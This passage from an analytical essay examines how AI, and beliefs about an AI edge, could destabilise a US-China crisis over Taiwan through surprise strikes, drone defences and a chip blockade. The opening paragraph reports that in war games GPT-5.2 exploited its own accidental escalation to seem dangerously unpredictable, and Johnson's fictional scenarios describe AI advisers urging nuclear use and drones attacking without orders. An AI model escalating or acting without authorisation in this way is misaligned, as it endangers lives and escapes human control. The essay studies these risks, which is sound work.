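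American officials using the new channel for AI incidents would need evidence that the attack was an accident. They could stop the agents and hand over records of the agents' actions, but they would have reason to withhold any that might reveal the agents' methods or weaknesses in American systems. The country responsible might even prefer to stay silent. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 treated its own accidental escalation as a chance to appear dangerously unpredictable.

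Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would give armed forces a regular forum for sharing information about their autonomous systems, so they would not have to start explaining those systems during a crisis. An agreement limited to military systems would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the agents belonged to a private company.

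## How a perceived AI edge could play out over Taiwan

An accident like the Hugging Face attack would be most dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan. China's Communist Party has claimed the island since 1949 and says it may use force to take it. The United States has long been deliberately vague about whether it would fight for Taiwan. President Biden said repeatedly that it would, and President Trump has been less clear. But the United States arms the island, and abandoning it would make American promises to Japan and other allies harder to believe. If crises between nuclear powers are won by the side willing to take more risk, both governments would take large risks over Taiwan.

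A war over Taiwan would probably begin with conventional and cyber attacks, which nuclear weapons deter less well than they deter nuclear ones. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could decide who can build the best AI.

### Why a stable nuclear balance can encourage smaller wars

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a more stable nuclear balance between two countries makes the peace between them less stable at lower levels of violence. If each government is sure that the other won't start a nuclear war, it has less to fear from starting a smaller war. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox.

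Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, distinguishes two versions of the paradox. In the "red-line" version, fear of nuclear war reliably limits how far any fight escalates, so limited attacks carry almost no nuclear risk. In the "brinkmanship" version, any limited fight could get out of control, and governments use that shared danger to pressure each other. Johnson thinks the first version dominates among policymakers but the second is closer to the truth.

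The best-known test of the stability-instability paradox came in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, when Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir. India drove them back without crossing the line that divides Kashmir, and the war stayed limited. Pakistan was willing to attack a nuclear-armed neighbour, as the paradox predicts, but one war isn't enough evidence to tell whether nuclear deterrence prevented escalation or the two countries were lucky.

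Suppose China would gain 1 unit of value from a limited attack and lose 100 in a nuclear war. If the attack had a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected loss would be 5, and China would hold back. If both countries' nuclear forces became so secure that the chance fell to 0.5%, the expected loss would be only 0.5, and the attack would look worthwhile. If this raised the yearly chance of a limited attack from 0.5% to 10%, the yearly chance of nuclear war would double, from 0.025% to 0.05%, even though each attack would be a tenth as likely to lead to one.

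Robert Jervis made the same point with a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Better brakes wouldn't make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before. Johnson expects AI in nuclear warning and command systems to have this effect. So if AI parity kept both countries' nuclear forces safe, as Fearon hopes, it could still make a conventional war over Taiwan more tempting. Much would depend on whether either side thought it could win.

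### A plan to disable American forces at the start

Chinese commanders might come to believe that their AI can find most of the American ships and aircraft in the western Pacific, assign a missile to each within minutes, and break into the networks that connect those forces. They could then plan to destroy or blind them in the first hours of a war and take Taiwan before reinforcements arrive.

The opening of such a war would resemble the war games described in *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), in which China first attacks satellites, digital networks and navigation signals, and then launches thousands of air and missile strikes. The Pentagon also lists a "firepower strike" among China's options for taking Taiwan, alongside an invasion and possibly a blockade, according to the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026).

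China would first have to decide whether to attack American forces at all, because the United States might stay out of the war. Suppose Chinese planners think they have an 80% chance of taking Taiwan if the United States stays out and a 30% chance if it joins with its forces intact. They think a surprise attack on American forces would give them a 50% chance, but would certainly bring the United States into the war. Leaving American forces alone then gives China better odds as long as the chance of American intervention is below 60%. If the planners come to believe that AI has raised the surprise attack's chance of success to 65%, that threshold falls to 30%. Believing in an AI edge could therefore lead China to attack American forces even if it thought the United States would otherwise probably stay out.

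The best-known public war games suggest that China could inflict heavy losses on the United States and still lose. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) simulated a 2026 Chinese invasion 24 times. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* reports that the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing in most runs, but that the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The Taiwanese broadcaster PTS reported that Taiwan lost 26 destroyers and frigates. China lost 138 ships, 155 fighter jets and about 10,000 soldiers killed.

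CSIS assumed in the games that American forces would join the fight, and it published the results in early 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI. The results are useful evidence that China would need more than a successful first day, because its transport ships would still have to cross the strait under fire, but they are weaker evidence about what AI could do to American bases and networks. A Chinese planner who believed in an AI edge could dismiss them as out of date.

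The war could turn nuclear if American commanders responded with a blinding attack, which Lim and Fearon warn China could take as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Chinese attacks on satellites and networks could similarly damage American nuclear warning or command systems. Cyber attacks could also harm civilians in the United States. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* that members of Congress took part in a CSIS exercise about a war over Taiwan in July 2026, in which they had to respond to AI-enabled Chinese cyber attacks on American infrastructure. Attacks on hospitals or water supplies might make American voters less willing to accept a quick settlement, much as Pearl Harbor ended American reluctance to fight Japan.

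Preventing this war would be safer than trying to stop it once it had started. Lim and Fearon propose conventional missiles that could survive the first strike, which would leave China with little to gain from attacking. American commanders could also spread aircraft over more airfields and practise fighting without their usual networks. China's doubts about whether the attack would work might also help deter it, because it could not rehearse the attack on the real enemy, just as it could not rehearse a disarming nuclear strike.

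### Drones that could stop an invasion

AI might instead favour the defenders. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Drones would slow the invasion while other American forces arrived. Pettyjohn and Campbell, of the Center for a New American Security, think the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States, because Taiwan could launch cheap short-range drones from its own shores.

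Their plan has four layers. From 80 to 40 kilometres offshore, long-range drones, drone boats, underwater drones and cruise missiles would attack any ship they met. From 40 to 5 kilometres, drones would lay sea mines and attack the landing craft that the mines slowed. Over the last 5 kilometres, which landing craft would take about ten minutes to cross, soldiers on shore could aim small drones and rockets by eye. On the beach, mines would hold the surviving troops in place for more drones to attack.

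This plan needs only modest AI. China would jam satellite navigation and radio links, so a long-range drone would have to find its own way and recognise a ship without help. Drones near the beach could use a simple solution that Ukrainian companies have already built, in which the operator marks a target on a screen and the drone keeps flying towards it if the signal is lost. Having more working drones would matter much more for this plan than having more powerful AI models.

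Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a Taiwanese raid with 100 long-range attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten Chinese ships, while the drones alone would damage only two or three. China has more than 140 large surface warships, as well as transports and civilian vessels. At those rates, damaging 100 ships would take 1,000 drones and 500 missiles, or about 4,000 drones if Taiwan had no missiles left.

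### Who has the drones

The United States has begun to field such weapons but has sent many of them elsewhere. In 2026 one Pentagon office delivered more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to American forces in the Middle East, at a cost of about $782 million, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). More than 24,000 were defences against enemy drones, just over 1,300 were one-way attack drones, and more than 100 were drone boats or underwater drones. If launched in raids of 100, the attack drones would damage about 26 to 39 ships, by Pettyjohn and Campbell's estimate.

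Most of the larger American numbers are still plans. The Pentagon intends to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a recent competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The US Air Force aims to have 500 uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside its fighters by 2032 (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*). Small drones can't fly far enough to reach the strait from Guam or Japan, so they would be of little use to American forces there.

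Pettyjohn and Campbell report that Taiwan makes an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year and wants to make 180,000 a year by 2028. Ukraine makes about 200,000 a month. Taiwanese factories have higher costs because they avoid Chinese parts. President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion, of which about NT$900 billion would go to American weapons and NT$300 billion to Taiwanese ones.

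China publishes no comparable count of its military drones, but its companies dominate the civilian drone market. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) describes how its armed forces are turning lessons from Ukraine into new training, purchases and units. China could use its own drones to exhaust Taiwan's air defences and hunt the teams that launch Taiwan's drones. Each side can therefore find reasons to think the drone balance favours it. American planners can point to Ukraine's success against Russian warships in the Black Sea, and Chinese planners can point to their country's drone factories.

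### Taiwan's slow start with AI

Taiwan's armed forces would be the first to fight, and they have barely begun to use AI. *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*, by Chao and Bresnick (2026), reviews the nearly 50 articles on AI that Taiwan's military journals and the defence ministry's think tank have published since 2023. The same sources published nearly 90 on drones and other uncrewed systems. Only about a third of the AI articles discussed Taiwan's own problems with the technology, such as poor data, weak digital infrastructure and too few skilled people. The defence ministry has no common technical standards for AI, so the army, navy and air force could each buy systems that don't work together.

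The ministry has set up an AI office, which is looking first at image recognition and cyber defence. Training is also changing. In August 2026, Taiwan limited internet access during a major exercise for the first time and tested whether commanders could improvise (Lee, *Taiwan launches major war games to test command flexibility*, 2026). In September, its forces held their first joint exercise with several types of attack drone (The Straits Times, *Taiwan holds first joint drill using multiple attack drones in modernisation push*, 2026).

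Even if American and Chinese AI were equally good, China might have a large AI advantage over Taiwan's forces in the first days of a war. The United States could share its software, but Taiwanese units would need compatible data and time to practise.

### How a defensive edge could start a war

If American and Taiwanese leaders became confident that drones would stop an invasion, Washington might take risks it now avoids, such as stationing more troops on the island or receiving its president on an official visit. Beijing could see these as steps towards independence and respond with a blockade. American leaders would then face a different kind of war from the invasion they felt protected against, because drones designed to sink landing craft would do little to break a blockade.

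Beijing might also think its chance to invade was disappearing. If Taiwan could increase production from 10,000 drones a year to 180,000 by 2028, Chinese planners who thought an invasion possible today might expect it to be hopeless in two years. By the logic of preventive war, a fast decline in China's chances is more dangerous than a slow one. In this scenario, China would move first, invading before the new drones reached Taiwan's units.

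Taiwan could reduce the danger by choosing weapons that can't reach China, but Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to have attack drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres so that crews can launch them from all over the island. The strait is about 170 kilometres wide, so the same drones could hit ports and airfields on the Chinese coast. Chinese leaders would have to trust Taiwan to use them only against ships.

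The best reason to doubt that China would rush is that an invasion already looks very hard. China would lose little by letting its chance to invade pass if the invasion would have failed anyway. According to one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite, China's navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, whereas the Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy. Taiwan's few suitable beaches are so small that landing craft would have to arrive in waves of about 20. The troops would then have to fight through mountain passes and cities to reach Taipei, while more ships brought food, fuel and ammunition across the strait.

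Losses on the early trips would do the most harm, because a sunk ship can't come back for more troops. Suppose China had no extra ships and made five trips. Without losses, it would land 95,000 troops. If a fifth of the remaining ships sank on each approach with everyone aboard, it would land about 51,000. If it lost 30% each time, it would land about 37,000. AI could help China choose safer routes and find more of the defenders, but it wouldn't increase the number of troops or tanks each ship can carry. China also plans to use civilian ferries and cargo ships, which would add capacity, but these are easier to sink and most can't unload on a beach.

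These difficulties make an early invasion unlikely unless Chinese leaders badly misjudge them. Subordinates who know that Xi wants the armed forces ready by 2027 may not want to tell him that they aren't. If an AI planning system relied on their optimistic reports, its plans would also understate the difficulties.

### A blockade to slow American AI

Taiwan's chip factories could give China a different reason to act if Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is about to gain a lasting lead in AI, and that the lead depends on chips from Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Nvidia's next main AI system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and that OpenAI has turned to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of advanced chips, for the first chip of its own design. American export controls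 already keep the best of these chips from China, so a halt in production would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI.

China could begin by sending its coast guard to inspect and seize ships bound for Taiwan. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, distinguishes a blockade, which is an act of war under international law, from a quarantine, which isn't. Since Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, it could call the inspections an internal legal matter. Cyber attacks could add to the pressure. Organisers of an October 2026 exercise think Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and coerce Taiwan without starting an open war (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*).

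The inspectors could halt Taiwan's chip production by stopping fuel shipments, even though the chips usually leave by air. Chip factories use huge amounts of electricity, and Taiwan imports most of its fuel. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) presents 26 wargames of a blockade in 2028. With no imports, Taiwan's coal would run out in the ninth week, and electricity production would fall to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services. Chip production would have stopped by then, even if no missiles had hit the factories.

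In most of the games, the organisers set in advance how far each side would go. In one of these, China attacked ships near Taiwan while the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys. Taiwan's electricity supply fell to 35% of its peacetime level, then recovered fully by the end of the 20 weeks. But the convoys lost more than a hundred merchant ships, both sides lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and thousands of people were killed or wounded.

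In five other games, the teams could choose how far to escalate. Some fought at a high level of violence, and others found a way out. Most were reluctant to escalate but did so anyway, according to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025). This supports the brinkmanship version of the paradox, though five games are too few to estimate how often a real blockade would escalate out of control. The organisers mainly varied how far each side would go, not the quality of its AI, so the escalation didn't require an AI edge.

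A blockade would be a poor way to win the AI race. Chips already in American data centres would keep running, so a 20-week halt in chip production would delay the growth of American computing power by about five months, plus the time needed to restart the factories. China might nearly close the American lead of about seven or eight months, but only by risking war with the United States. It would also lose Nvidia's H200 chips, which TSMC makes, and invite the United States to sabotage Chinese chip factories in return.

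Destroying TSMC's factories would cause a much longer delay, because replacing them would take years. China would also lose its bargaining power, because it could offer to end a blockade in return for concessions but would have nothing to offer once it had destroyed the factories. The strike would hurt Chinese companies that buy less advanced Taiwanese chips and turn much of the world against China.

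American or Taiwanese leaders might destroy the factories instead, to keep them from China. In a 2021 article in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that the United States and Taiwan should try to deter an invasion by threatening to do this. The threat would deter China only if the chips were its reason for invading.

Several things could stop a blockade from turning into a wider war. Taiwan could store more fuel and keep its nuclear power available, and the United States could prepare merchant ships and insurance before a crisis. Each convoy would take days to organise, so leaders would have more time to negotiate than in a missile war. The CSIS report on the games recommends giving Beijing a way to end the blockade without major Taiwanese concessions. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, who took part in the discussion of the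 games, warned that weapons bought to defeat an invasion aren't the ones Taiwan would need against a blockade. Money spent on beach drones could therefore leave Taiwan more exposed to a blockade.

### Whether chips restrain both sides

Some people hope that Taiwan's chip factories protect it, because a war would cut off supply to both the United States and China. The argument is stronger for the United States, whose companies would lose the chips their AI plans depend on. That gives Washington a good reason to avoid provoking a war, but also a stronger reason to fight if China starts one.

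China seems to be preparing to do without TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad. If China wanted Taiwan mainly for its factories, it would have little reason to cut its own companies off from them. China would also lose less from a war if it no longer needed the factories, which would weaken any restraint they now provide.

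American dependence on Taiwan's chips may fall too. Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by 2029, though shortages of workers and water could slow the new factories in Arizona. If these plans succeed, a blockade would do less to slow American AI, and China would have less reason to try one for that purpose. But Beijing might also suspect that the United States cared less about defending the island, which could make an invasion more likely.

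### Comparison with Johnson's scenarios

Johnson uses two fictional wars, both set in 2030, to challenge the idea that nuclear weapons limit how far a conflict can escalate. In the first, a longer version of the crisis between two AI advisers, the systems advise using nuclear weapons 85 minutes after a boat collision. The nuclear exchange that follows kills millions. Investigators can't reconstruct why the systems gave that advice, partly because nobody could keep full records. The story assumes that the United States has accepted that it can't escape Chinese nuclear retaliation, so the exchange happens despite a stable nuclear balance.

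In the second, an ailing Xi invades Taiwan to secure his legacy. Chinese fighters and drones destroy most of the island's air defences. Some of the drones are low on power and out of contact with their commanders when underwater drones warn them that an American carrier group is approaching, so they attack without orders and cripple the carrier. The Pentagon sends a B-21 bomber to strike the naval base on Hainan where China keeps its nuclear-armed submarines. Beijing thinks the United States is trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent, so it attacks American bases in Japan and Guam and explodes a nuclear weapon high above the sea off Hawaii as a warning. Each side means its actions to be limited, but neither can make this clear to the other.

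| Scenario | What AI changes | Time leaders have to change course |
|---|---|---|
| China disables American forces | Confidence that a surprise attack will work | Weeks before the attack, hours after it |
| Drones make an invasion harder | How soon China must act, or how much risk Washington takes | Months or years |
| China blockades Taiwan to slow American AI | The reason to attack | Weeks or months |
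| Johnson's war between AI advisers | The advice leaders receive | 85 minutes |
| Johnson's invasion | Whether a person approves the attack on the carrier | Probably hours |

Johnson's stories are mostly about losing control once a crisis has begun, but believing in an AI edge is dangerous earlier, when leaders are deciding whether to start one. The two dangers could combine, because a government that expected AI to win the war quickly would probably also have given AI more control over its weapons.

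The second story is closer to the war in which China tries to disable American forces, since in both the danger of nuclear war comes from attacks on weapons and bases with conventional and nuclear roles. But AI matters less in it than it first seems. Chinese officers might have ordered the attack on the carrier themselves, and people in Washington made the most dangerous decision, to bomb a base full of nuclear-armed submarines. If they had chosen a different target, China might not have feared for its nuclear forces. Rules about which bases to leave alone could therefore do as much good as rules about autonomous drones. Johnson also accepts that commanders in the first story might have found more time to think and stopped the escalation.

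A 2022 war game run by the Center for a New American Security gives some support to the ending of the second story. Johnson notes that both sides crossed limits they didn't know the other had set. The game's organisers concluded that China might use a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, despite its promise never to use one first.

### When politics outweighs the technology

Chinese leaders wanted Taiwan long before AI was a concern. In May 2026 Xi told Trump that it was "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations". A technical edge might help China's leaders judge whether they could win a war, but they would still have to decide whether taking Taiwan was worth fighting one and whether they could tolerate staying at peace.

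Suppose that winning a war over Taiwan would leave China's leaders 70 points better off than a tolerable peace would, after subtracting the war's harms, and that losing would leave them 80 points worse off, perhaps in part because they could lose power. They would attack only if they thought their chance of winning was above 53%. That threshold depends on what they expect from peace.

| What China's leaders expect from peace | Value of peace | Chance of winning needed to attack |
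|---|---|---|
| Good prospects of peaceful unification | 20 | 67% |
| The present situation continues | 0 | 53% |
| Taiwan slowly drifts away | −20 | 40% |
| Taiwan is about to declare independence | −50 | 20% |

If AI raised their estimated chance of winning from 35% to 45%, they would still not attack in the first two rows. In the third row they would now go to war, and in the fourth they would have attacked anyway. An AI edge is therefore most dangerous when relations are already bad but not yet desperate.

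The thresholds also help explain why it is hard to tell what has kept the peace so far. China might be holding back because it expects to lose, or because it still hopes to get Taiwan without fighting. Admiral Swift complained in the CSIS discussion that people often credit deterrence for wars that haven't happened, without studying why they didn't. If hope of peaceful unification has been a major reason for China's restraint, better drones can't replace it. Washington and Taipei would need to make an invasion look unlikely to succeed while leaving Beijing some hope of a peaceful alternative.
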